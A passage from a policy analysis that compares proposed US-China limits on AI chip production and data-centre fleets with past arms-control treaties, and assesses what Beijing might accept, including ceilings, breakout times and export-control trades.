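If a government carried out the threat behind Plan A and destroyed the other side's computers, inspectors would probably lose access to the surviving chips and plants when other governments most needed to know about them.

### The Washington ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty is the nearest precedent for a fleet ceiling. The treaty (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It defined capital ships as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that were above 10,000 tons or had guns with a calibre above 8 inches.

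The treaty combined this ceiling with limits on production. With a few exceptions, the powers could not start building new capital ships for ten years, and after that they could replace a ship only when it was 20 years old. Once the new ship was complete, the owner had six months to make the old one unfit for war and 18 months to finish scrapping it. The MIRI draft's optional production limit has no such rule.

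The United States had to scrap 28 capital ships, finished or under construction, according to the encyclopedia entry *Five-Power Naval Treaty*. The treaty specified how, down to removing guns, range-finders and radio equipment, and it banned turning a scrapped ship back into a warship. It also let owners strengthen a merchant ship's decks in peacetime to carry guns of up to 6 inches, but allowed no other peacetime preparations for arming it. Bandwidth limits on inference pods would serve a similar purpose, since they leave a civilian machine in use but make it slower to convert.

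The interwar naval treaties did not provide for inspectors. Each government told the others when it laid a keel, when it completed a ship, and the ship's tonnage and dimensions. A government could hardly hide a battleship during the years it took to build, but other governments could not check its tonnage. Italy and Japan both built cruisers well above the 10,000-ton limit. Counting chips but taking their computing power on trust would have the same weakness.

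Competition also moved to ships outside the tonnage limits. Cruisers, destroyers and submarines could not exceed 10,000 tons each, but a navy could have any number of them, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* explains. The powers competed in building them until another treaty in 1930. Japan also used an exception for aircraft carriers to convert two hulls meant for large gun-armed ships into the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. A chip treaty that counted only HBM could similarly shift competition to accelerators without it.

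Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and got 60 percent. American codebreakers had read Japan's instructions and knew the lowest ratio it would accept, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*. In return for Japan's acceptance, Britain and the United States agreed not to strengthen many of their Pacific bases. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this left Japan dominant in the western Pacific.

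Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio anyway. In November 1934 Hirosi Saito, Japan's ambassador in Washington, called for a common upper limit for all navies, the Press Association's *No Ratios* reported. The next month he delivered Japan's notice of withdrawal. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he said that his government wanted to end the ratio system and had no intention of "naval aggrandisement".

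The treaty required two years' notice, so its limits held until the end of 1936. Japan laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, at nearly twice the old limit of 35,000 tons, and commissioned it in December 1941. Other navies therefore had seven years between Japan's notice and the finished ship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not much alarmed because they expected to win any new arms race. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) concludes that a state's capacity to produce weapons matters greatly, along with the weapons it already has.

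American chip production gives Washington a similar advantage in a long race, but much less protection against a single training run that takes weeks.

### Launchers without missiles in SALT I

In May 1972, the American and Soviet governments signed the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, part of the first round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The agreement limited only what negotiators could count from outside. It froze the number of fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and also limited launchers on submarines.

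Satellites could photograph a missile silo but not the inside of a factory or a warehouse. The agreement prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding launchers from them. It expressly did not require changes to existing construction and assembly practices, so missile plants could continue working indoors as before. Either side could make and store spare missiles, and could replace old missiles with better ones.

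A spare missile is of limited use without a launcher, so the freeze still restrained a first strike. The larger gap was the lack of a limit on warheads per missile. Both governments put several warheads on one missile, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads while the number of launchers hardly changed. A ceiling on the number of data centres, which satellites can also see, would fail in the same way if each held more and faster chips.

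The negotiators tried to close some of these gaps in SALT II, signed in 1979. It restricted the storage of extra missiles at launch sites and banned systems for reloading silos quickly. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, also promised to build no more than 30 Backfire bombers a year. That was a production quota, but it came as a side assurance without plant inspections, so the Americans had to rely on their own intelligence to check it.

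SALT I expired in October 1977, and both governments said they would keep observing it while they negotiated. SALT II never entered into force. The United States stopped observing the limits of both agreements in 1986.

### Inspectors at the missile plant gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered production as well as stocks. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and they had eliminated 2,692 by mid-1991.

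Permitted and banned products could be hard to tell apart at the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, as they can be at chip fabs. The plant assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The treaty therefore let American inspectors watch the plant's gates day and night for up to 13 years. Soviet inspectors could do the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 people at the other's plant.

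At Votkinsk, the inspectors measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. They could X-ray missile canisters and have a few opened each year. They had no right to walk through the assembly halls, so the plant kept most of its manufacturing secrets. Counting chips at the exit of a packaging plant could keep a fab's yields secret in the same way, though it would leave some doubt about whether any dies had gone missing.

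Inspecting chip production would be harder than inspecting missile production at Votkinsk, for two reasons. First, a missile needs a truck or a railway wagon, whereas an accelerator package fits in a hand. Second, inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for a banned product, so finding one SS-20 would have proved a violation. Under a quota, each chip may be lawful, so inspectors have to count the total accurately. The example fab that makes 960,000 accelerators a year would ship about 2,600 a day.

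Gate monitoring at Russia's Votkinsk missile plant under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied the violation, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. A different manufacturer, Novator, made the missile, so inspectors at Votkinsk would probably have missed it even if they had stayed. Monitoring a chip-packaging plant would likewise reveal little about a secret plant elsewhere.

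### A production ban that leaves stocks alone

The proposed fissile material cut-off treaty is the closest arms-control parallel to a chip quota that leaves existing chips untouched. It would ban the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, agreed on a mandate for a verifiable ban. Over the next 30 years, the Conference formally worked on the treaty for only a few weeks, in 1998.

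The mandate did not settle whether the treaty would cover states' existing material, though it let any delegation raise the subject. Nuclear-armed states have mostly wanted to limit future production only. Several other states object that this would do nothing about the many tonnes of material already available for weapons and give an advantage to the states that had produced the most.

Pakistan has the most direct interest in the dispute, because it believes a halt would lock in India's larger stock. It also objects to a 2008 decision by nuclear suppliers to let India import reactor fuel, which could free India's own uranium for weapons. In 2009 the Conference agreed on a programme of work that included negotiations. Because the Conference works by consensus, Pakistan was then able to block the programme.

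A quota on new chips would put China in a position similar to Pakistan's. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power, and that ratio would last if both countries only replaced chips that wore out. Japan rejected a treaty that gave it 60 percent of the American tonnage, and such a quota would hold China to about 14 percent of American computing power. If the quota also let American companies keep importing chips from Taiwan, China could make Pakistan's second complaint too.

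Including stocks would answer the objection but make verification harder. Inspectors would have to establish how much material each state had made over decades, partly from old and incomplete records. Chip inspectors would face the same problem with smuggled accelerators.

### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

Plutonium and enriched uranium last for thousands of years or more, while AI chips typically last only a few. Old fleets would therefore wear out under a chip quota, whereas old stocks of fissile material would remain after a production cut-off. In the long run, the size of a state's fleet equals the number of chips it adds each year multiplied by the number of years a chip lasts. If one state starts with 14 million chips and another with 2 million, each adds the million a year that its quota allows, and every chip lasts four years, both will have 4 million after four years.

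That convergence would greatly weaken the objection about stocks, but it would also make the larger state unlikely to accept equal quotas. Convergence also depends on owners retiring their chips. They now replace many because newer chips do more work for the same electricity, and they would have less reason to do so if a treaty also stopped chip design from improving.

The short life of chips also has a drawback for arms control. The naval powers could stop building capital ships for ten years because a ship lasted 20, but a ten-year halt in chipmaking would leave few working accelerators anywhere. A state has to keep replacing worn-out chips, so it must keep its plants open and its engineers in practice. As long as the treaty permits widespread use of AI, some reserve of production capacity is unavoidable.

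Civilian use also makes deep cuts in chips more disruptive. Iran's power reactor ran on Russian fuel, which did not count towards the 300-kilogram limit, and Iran could store its surplus centrifuges without cutting off anyone's electricity. Storing accelerators would deprive companies and the public of services they use every day. Iran gave up about three-quarters of its enriching capacity, measured in machines, for one year of breakout time. To keep a 10²⁸ FLOP run two years away, China would have to give up about six-sevenths of its chips.

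Enrichment technology also changes more slowly than AI, yet the Iran deal still had to restrict research. Iran could design new types of centrifuge on a computer but needed approval before testing a prototype. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb did not change much during the deal, whereas the FLOP needed for a given AI capability may fall by two-thirds a year. If the uranium requirement fell at that rate, it would drop from 25 kilograms to about 300 grams in four years. A fixed ceiling on chips would therefore need frequent revision, whereas the Washington treaty scheduled its technical review for after eight years.

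*AI breakout time* (2026), which proposes choosing the breakout time first and then setting chip limits to fit it, identifies a further difference: an atomic bomb does not help to build the next bomb, but AI chips can run models that help to develop better models. Breakout time is therefore harder to estimate for AI than it was for Iran. Iran's breakout time covered only the production of bomb material at declared plants, although American officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

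The politics differ most. In the Iran deal, six powers, five of them with nuclear weapons, limited a state that had none, and the parties wrote into the text that it set no precedent for other states. The United States could not impose terms on China in that way. Negotiations with China would be more like the Washington conference, where the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, many of them still under construction, before he told Britain and Japan what they should give up. A comparable opening for chips would be for the United States to offer to retire part of its stock of AI chips, the largest in the world.

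## Beijing's statements and conduct: what it might accept

China seems to have no official position on limiting AI chip production, so its response to an American offer to retire chips can only be inferred. Its policies and arms control record suggest that it would find a production quota harder to accept than a training cap, but that it might accept some limit on chips if the United States, which has far more of them, gave up enough in return.

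### Official statements

China's domestic policies call for more chips and more AI. In its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), published in October 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee urged "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other technologies. The State Council's AI Plus policy, issued two months earlier, aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It also supports work on Chinese AI chips and very large computing clusters.

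A training cap is compatible with the adoption targets, because people could keep using existing models as widely as they liked. A quota or a tight fleet ceiling would make the targets harder to reach. Xi Jinping presents the spread of AI as an economic success. He told business leaders in a November 2026 speech that large AI models had "emerged in large numbers" and that innovations had reached millions of households (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

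Beijing's main statement of AI principles addressed to other countries is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. It states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes using technological monopolies or unilateral coercion to disrupt the AI supply chain. A quota China negotiated would not be unilateral, so the initiative does not rule one out. But the equal-rights principle would make it awkward for Beijing to sign a treaty that gave China a smaller allowance than the United States.

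Chinese officials speak most bluntly about American chip controls. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. It requires licences for shipments to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The next day China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked to resolve the dispute through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

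A treaty would address Beijing's complaint that Washington acts alone. Its other complaint, that the rules hold back Chinese industry, would apply equally to a production quota.

### The 2026 summits

Donald Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and none of the meetings produced a limit on computing power.

After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). The dialogue's first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, China's Commerce Ministry announced (Global Times,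 *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). In such talks, officials could in principle trade limits on AI for tariff cuts or export licences.

The Washington summit later that month made the dialogue regular and added a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference is harmless in a communiqué, but a disagreement over the definition of an AI chip in a chip treaty could exempt a whole product line.

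Trump appeared at least as reluctant as Xi to accept restrictions. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said he was wary of new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Xi's appeal was general and committed China to nothing an inspector could measure.

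According to Bessent, the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Joe Biden and Xi had made a similar declaration about nuclear weapons in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side's restraint then depended on the other's, and both governments probably wanted the policy anyway. A chip quota is different because neither government would want to limit its own production unless the other did the same.

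MacCarthy and Schonander think the dialogue should be limited to technical experts sharing methods of testing models and reducing risks, with no bargaining and no discussion of export controls. They write that a 2024 meeting in Geneva went badly because the Americans sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. They cite McGuire, the former Biden administration official who forecast Huawei's output, as wanting to go further, with agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

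Their advice suits two governments with little trust in each other, and it matches what the dialogue has done so far. But a dialogue that excludes bargaining cannot produce a chip quota, so that would need separate negotiations, which have not begun.

### What the Chinese government has done

Beijing's handling of Nvidia's chips is better evidence of its priorities than its speeches are. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Reuters reported in November that the government had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

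Washington then began to allow sales of the much faster H200, but few orders followed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own "chip stack". Bessent had a political interest in playing down the sales, and American licensing conditions may have discouraged some buyers. Weak demand is an unlikely explanation, since Chinese companies were smuggling and renting foreign chips on a large scale. The most likely reason is that the government preferred to accept a short-term shortage if it helped Chinese chipmakers grow.

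China is also willing to control AI technology itself. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It would exempt technology that is already public. The Commerce Ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

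The draft makes it harder for Beijing to argue that states should never restrict AI hardware on security grounds. It also gives Chinese officials practice in defining a computing cluster and licensing what companies do with it. But it would restrict only what leaves the country, so it would not slow Chinese fabs, and it might help China's chip industry by keeping know-how at home.

Analysts disagree less about Beijing's short-term aims than about what those aims will lead to. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) concluded that Xi wanted to buy time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, and thought the May summit had moved the subject into a more pragmatic framework. Both could be right, but a government buying time for its chip plants would have good reason to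 hold friendly talks about AI risks, so such talks are little evidence that Beijing would accept a quota.

### Why a quota may be harder to accept than a training cap

A quota would restrict the industry that the Five-Year Plan treats as a national priority. China's leaders want a domestic supply of chips largely because Washington can cut off the foreign supply. If they accepted a low quota and the treaty then collapsed, China could be short of chips and still under American export controls. Under a training cap, China would keep its plants whether or not the treaty survived.

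A quota that let each country replace only its worn-out chips would preserve the American lead of roughly seven to one in computing power, and a quota fixed at current production would widen it. A training cap sets the same FLOP limit for everyone. It would leave American companies ahead at first, but Chinese companies could keep improving their models up to the cap. Beijing could present the cap as equal treatment, which would be hard to do with a quota that gave the United States at least seven new chips for each Chinese one.

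Secrecy is a further obstacle to a production quota, because inspections could help Washington find the suppliers that its export controls have missed. A training cap has secrecy problems too, but a data centre reveals less than a fab does about how China gets around American controls.

A quota on chip production would look as if China was agreeing to American policy, which already tries to limit how many advanced chips China can make. Chinese officials have spent years calling that policy illegitimate, and they would have to explain at home why they had now accepted it.

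### How a cap could favour China

The argument changes if the limit also binds the United States, because American computing power is growing much faster. Suppose the United States has 21 million H100-equivalents when China has 3 million. If American data centres kept receiving the equivalent of 72 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output each year, they would add more than 16 million a year. After four years, ignoring chips that wear out, the United States would have about 87 million and China, making a million a year, would have 7 million. The ratio would have grown from seven to one to more than 12 to one. If a treaty froze both countries' totals at the start, the ratio would stay at seven to one.

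China would therefore lose 4 million chips of growth under a freeze, and the United States would lose 66 million. A Chinese leader might consider that a good bargain if they thought China was falling further behind, or if they feared an American superintelligence more than a shortage of chips.

A leader who expected Chinese chipmakers to catch up would think a freeze on chip production meant giving up more. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei alone could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and a freeze would forbid most of that. Beijing's willingness to accept a cap probably depends on which forecast it believes. It should be more willing now, while Chinese output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is tiny, than after the new memory plants are running.

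Taiwan complicates a production quota on the American side, because TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that American companies use and the quota would have to cover its plants. The Compute Pause Button proposal lists Taiwan among the places that might set their own quotas. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would almost certainly refuse to sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a separate party. A fleet ceiling would largely avoid the problem, because it counts the chips in data centres, wherever they were made.

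### China's record with inspectors and numerical limits

China has let international inspectors into sensitive plants before, under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency that has been in force since 1989. Because China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it chooses which civilian sites to offer, and the agency chooses among them. The sites have included a Russian-supplied centrifuge enrichment plant at Hanzhong. In 2002 China became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to bring into force an Additional Protocol, which widens the agency's access to information and sites. Neither arrangement covers military plants, and China can take a site off the list. A chip treaty would need access to every relevant plant, including those whose owners Beijing would rather not identify.

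The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in 1997, is a closer precedent. China declared former chemical weapons plants and accepts routine inspections of its ordinary chemical industry. Companies report what they make, and inspectors check the reports under rules that protect trade secrets. The convention also limits each member to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes such as medicine and research. So China has no objection in principle to ceilings or to inspectors in commercial plants. But those chemicals have little commercial value, and the limit gave no rival a lasting lead.

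China's record with nuclear material is less encouraging. It is the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states that has not announced a halt to producing material for weapons, although outside experts think production stopped decades ago. It used to report its stock of civilian plutonium to the IAEA each year under voluntary guidelines, but stopped after 2017, while it was building new plants to separate more. Voluntary declarations by chip plants could likewise end just as production began to rise.

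Beijing has consistently refused limits on the number of its nuclear weapons while its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. China has more than 600 warheads, while the other two are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). In 2020 Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, said that China would gladly join talks if the United States came down to China's level, which he did not expect to happen. American and Chinese officials last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue the talks, blaming American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

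There are faint signs that China's position is shifting. Before the three-way summit with Russia in November 2026, Xi restated China's support for abolishing nuclear weapons but left out its usual condition that the two larger powers make deep cuts first. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. The leaders' joint statement contained no steps towards limits, and nobody has confirmed Trump's account. If it is accurate, Beijing will discuss freezing its arsenal at a lower level than the United States', but wants American cuts in return.

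A cut of 2,000 weapons would remove up to 40 percent of the American arsenal. Cutting an American fleet of 21 million H100-equivalents by the same share would remove 8.4 million and reduce the American lead over a Chinese fleet of 3 million from seven to one to about four to one.

### Setting the two ceilings

The table shows four possible ceilings, using the same illustrative fleets. Breakout time is for a Chinese run of 10²⁸ FLOP with a 60-day conversion delay and no new chips.

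| Terms | American fleet | Chinese fleet | China's breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fleets frozen | 21 million | 3 million | 156 days |
| Equal ceilings of 3 million | 3 million | 3 million | 156 days |
| Equal ceilings of 10 million | 10 million | 10 million | 89 days |
| US frozen; China adds 1 million a year for four years | 21 million | 7 million | 101 days |

Equal ceilings best fit what China has said about equal rights and what Fu said about warheads. With a ceiling of 3 million chips each, the United States would have to give up six of every seven chips, including many that serve customers around the world. No American government seems likely to agree to that when a freeze would provide the same breakout time. With a ceiling of 10 million, the United States would still lose more than half its chips, while China could more than triple its own and break out in 89 days instead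 of 156.

A ceiling that lets China catch up would be easier for Washington, which could keep every chip it had. But Washington would have to give up growth, and its lead would fall to three to one in four years. China would give up nothing in the first few years if its plants could make only a million H100-equivalents a year. The ceiling would constrain China only if Chinese production took off, so Washington would be accepting limits now in return for protection it might need later. Beijing would gain a legal right to a larger share, which it could show to critics at home.

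The agreement also becomes less stable as China catches up. In Gan's model of a pause, a follower with as much computing power as the leader needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter it from cheating. Some negotiators might therefore prefer to let China's computing power approach America's without matching it. But Japan's experience after 1922 suggests that China would come to resent a permanently lower ratio.

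### Foreign chips for slower domestic production

Washington could offer to sell China chips that it can monitor if China makes fewer of its own, which Washington cannot monitor. Suppose Chinese companies could buy 750,000 H200s a year with locks that the suppliers control, and China limited its own output to 250,000 H100-equivalents a year. China's supply of new chips would be the same as if its plants made a million a year. After four years it would have 7 million chips, assuming none wore out, but the suppliers could switch off 3 million of them if China left the treaty. With the remaining 4 million, China would need 132 days from withdrawal to complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, compared with 101 days with all 7 million. It would also take longer to rebuild its fleet if it had not built plants that could make a million chips a year.

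The United States would give up much of its current policy of denying China advanced chips, and Chinese companies could serve more users and do more AI research while the treaty lasted. If Chinese engineers defeated the locks, the United States would have enlarged the breakout reserve it was trying to limit. MacCarthy and Schonander reject even a milder trade, in which China would get better chips in exchange for restricting its open-source models.

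Beijing's conduct suggests that it would also be reluctant. It questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its chips, and this deal would require chips with built-in locks. It has also bought few H200s, even though buying them did not require it to slow its own plants. The deal might be more attractive if it let Chinese engineers inspect the locks and gave China a stockpile of spare parts, but either concession would make the locks easier to defeat.

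### Relief from export controls

Supporters of export controls see them as leverage. China's plants lack the best lithography machines and enough HBM, so Washington can offer things that Beijing wants and cannot yet make. Beijing's quick protests in November 2026 support this view, as does CSIS's assessment that Beijing hopes to forestall new controls. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, McGuire wants Washington to tighten controls and keep the largest possible lead, and argues that this would not rule out cooperation on AI safety.

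Critics reply that the controls themselves drive China to build its own plants. Every restriction gives Chinese chipmakers more customers and Beijing another reason to subsidise them. As the chipmakers improve, the controls become less useful in a negotiation. On this view, Washington should trade the controls away soon.

The H200 episode weakens the simple version of both arguments. China did not rush to buy when Washington relaxed its rules, so Beijing probably values permission to buy finished chips less than many Americans assumed. China also did not slow its own build-up. Years of controls had already convinced its leaders that foreign supply was unreliable, and one friendly decision could not undo that. Lifting controls without a treaty would therefore probably not stop the build-up, whatever first caused it.

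Allowing sales of HBM or chipmaking machines would be much more dangerous for Washington than some other concessions. It would relieve the shortages that hold back Chinese production, and Washington could not get the machines back after a withdrawal from the treaty. Without a production quota, these sales would speed up the problem the treaty was meant to solve. Even with a quota, China would have better plants to use if the quota ended.

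Letting Chinese companies rent chips in other countries is the safest concession Washington could make, because the chips' owners can quickly cut off a Chinese customer. Until then, Washington would give up some control over what Chinese developers do, and would need the owners to check for prohibited training. The chips would also still help Chinese companies meet demand at home. The rule of 16 November instead restricts the computing power that Washington could most easily cut off, which gives Beijing a further reason to build its own. However, the rule also means that Washington could offer to relax it and give up little by doing so.

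China also has leverage through its exports of rare earths, metals that many manufacturers need. It restricted those exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and Washington was still pressing it to restore supplies in September 2026, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Any deal on chip controls would probably have to include some promise about rare earths. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and a quota meant to last many years would need firmer guarantees than two-month extensions.

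### Declarations first and quotas later

The proposal closest to current diplomacy starts with sharing information. The two governments have already agreed to tell each other about serious AI incidents. They could next exchange yearly totals of the accelerators their plants make, then let inspectors count finished chips at a few packaging plants, and only later negotiate quotas. Chinese officials would not have to accept a smaller allowance at the start, and both sides would have better figures for the quota talks.

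Washington would have to open plants in the United States, including those TSMC and Intel run in Arizona, on the same terms. It would probably also have to promise not to use China's declarations to find and punish Huawei's suppliers. That promise would be hard to keep, and it would be even harder to prove that it had been kept, because American officials could always say they had learned of a supplier in some other way. Declaring only finished chips at first would reduce the problem, though inspectors could then miss diverted dies.

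Delay would be the larger drawback. If Chinese memory production grows as planned, a quota agreed in 2029 might require China to idle plants it had already paid for, and Beijing would find such a quota much harder to accept than one agreed in 2027.

The treaty could set the later quota at the start and have it take effect on a fixed date unless both governments agreed to postpone it. China could not then use the declaration period just to build, although it could still withdraw from the treaty before that date. To make withdrawal less attractive, Washington could release its concessions in stages, starting with rented computing power and withholding anything it could not take back.
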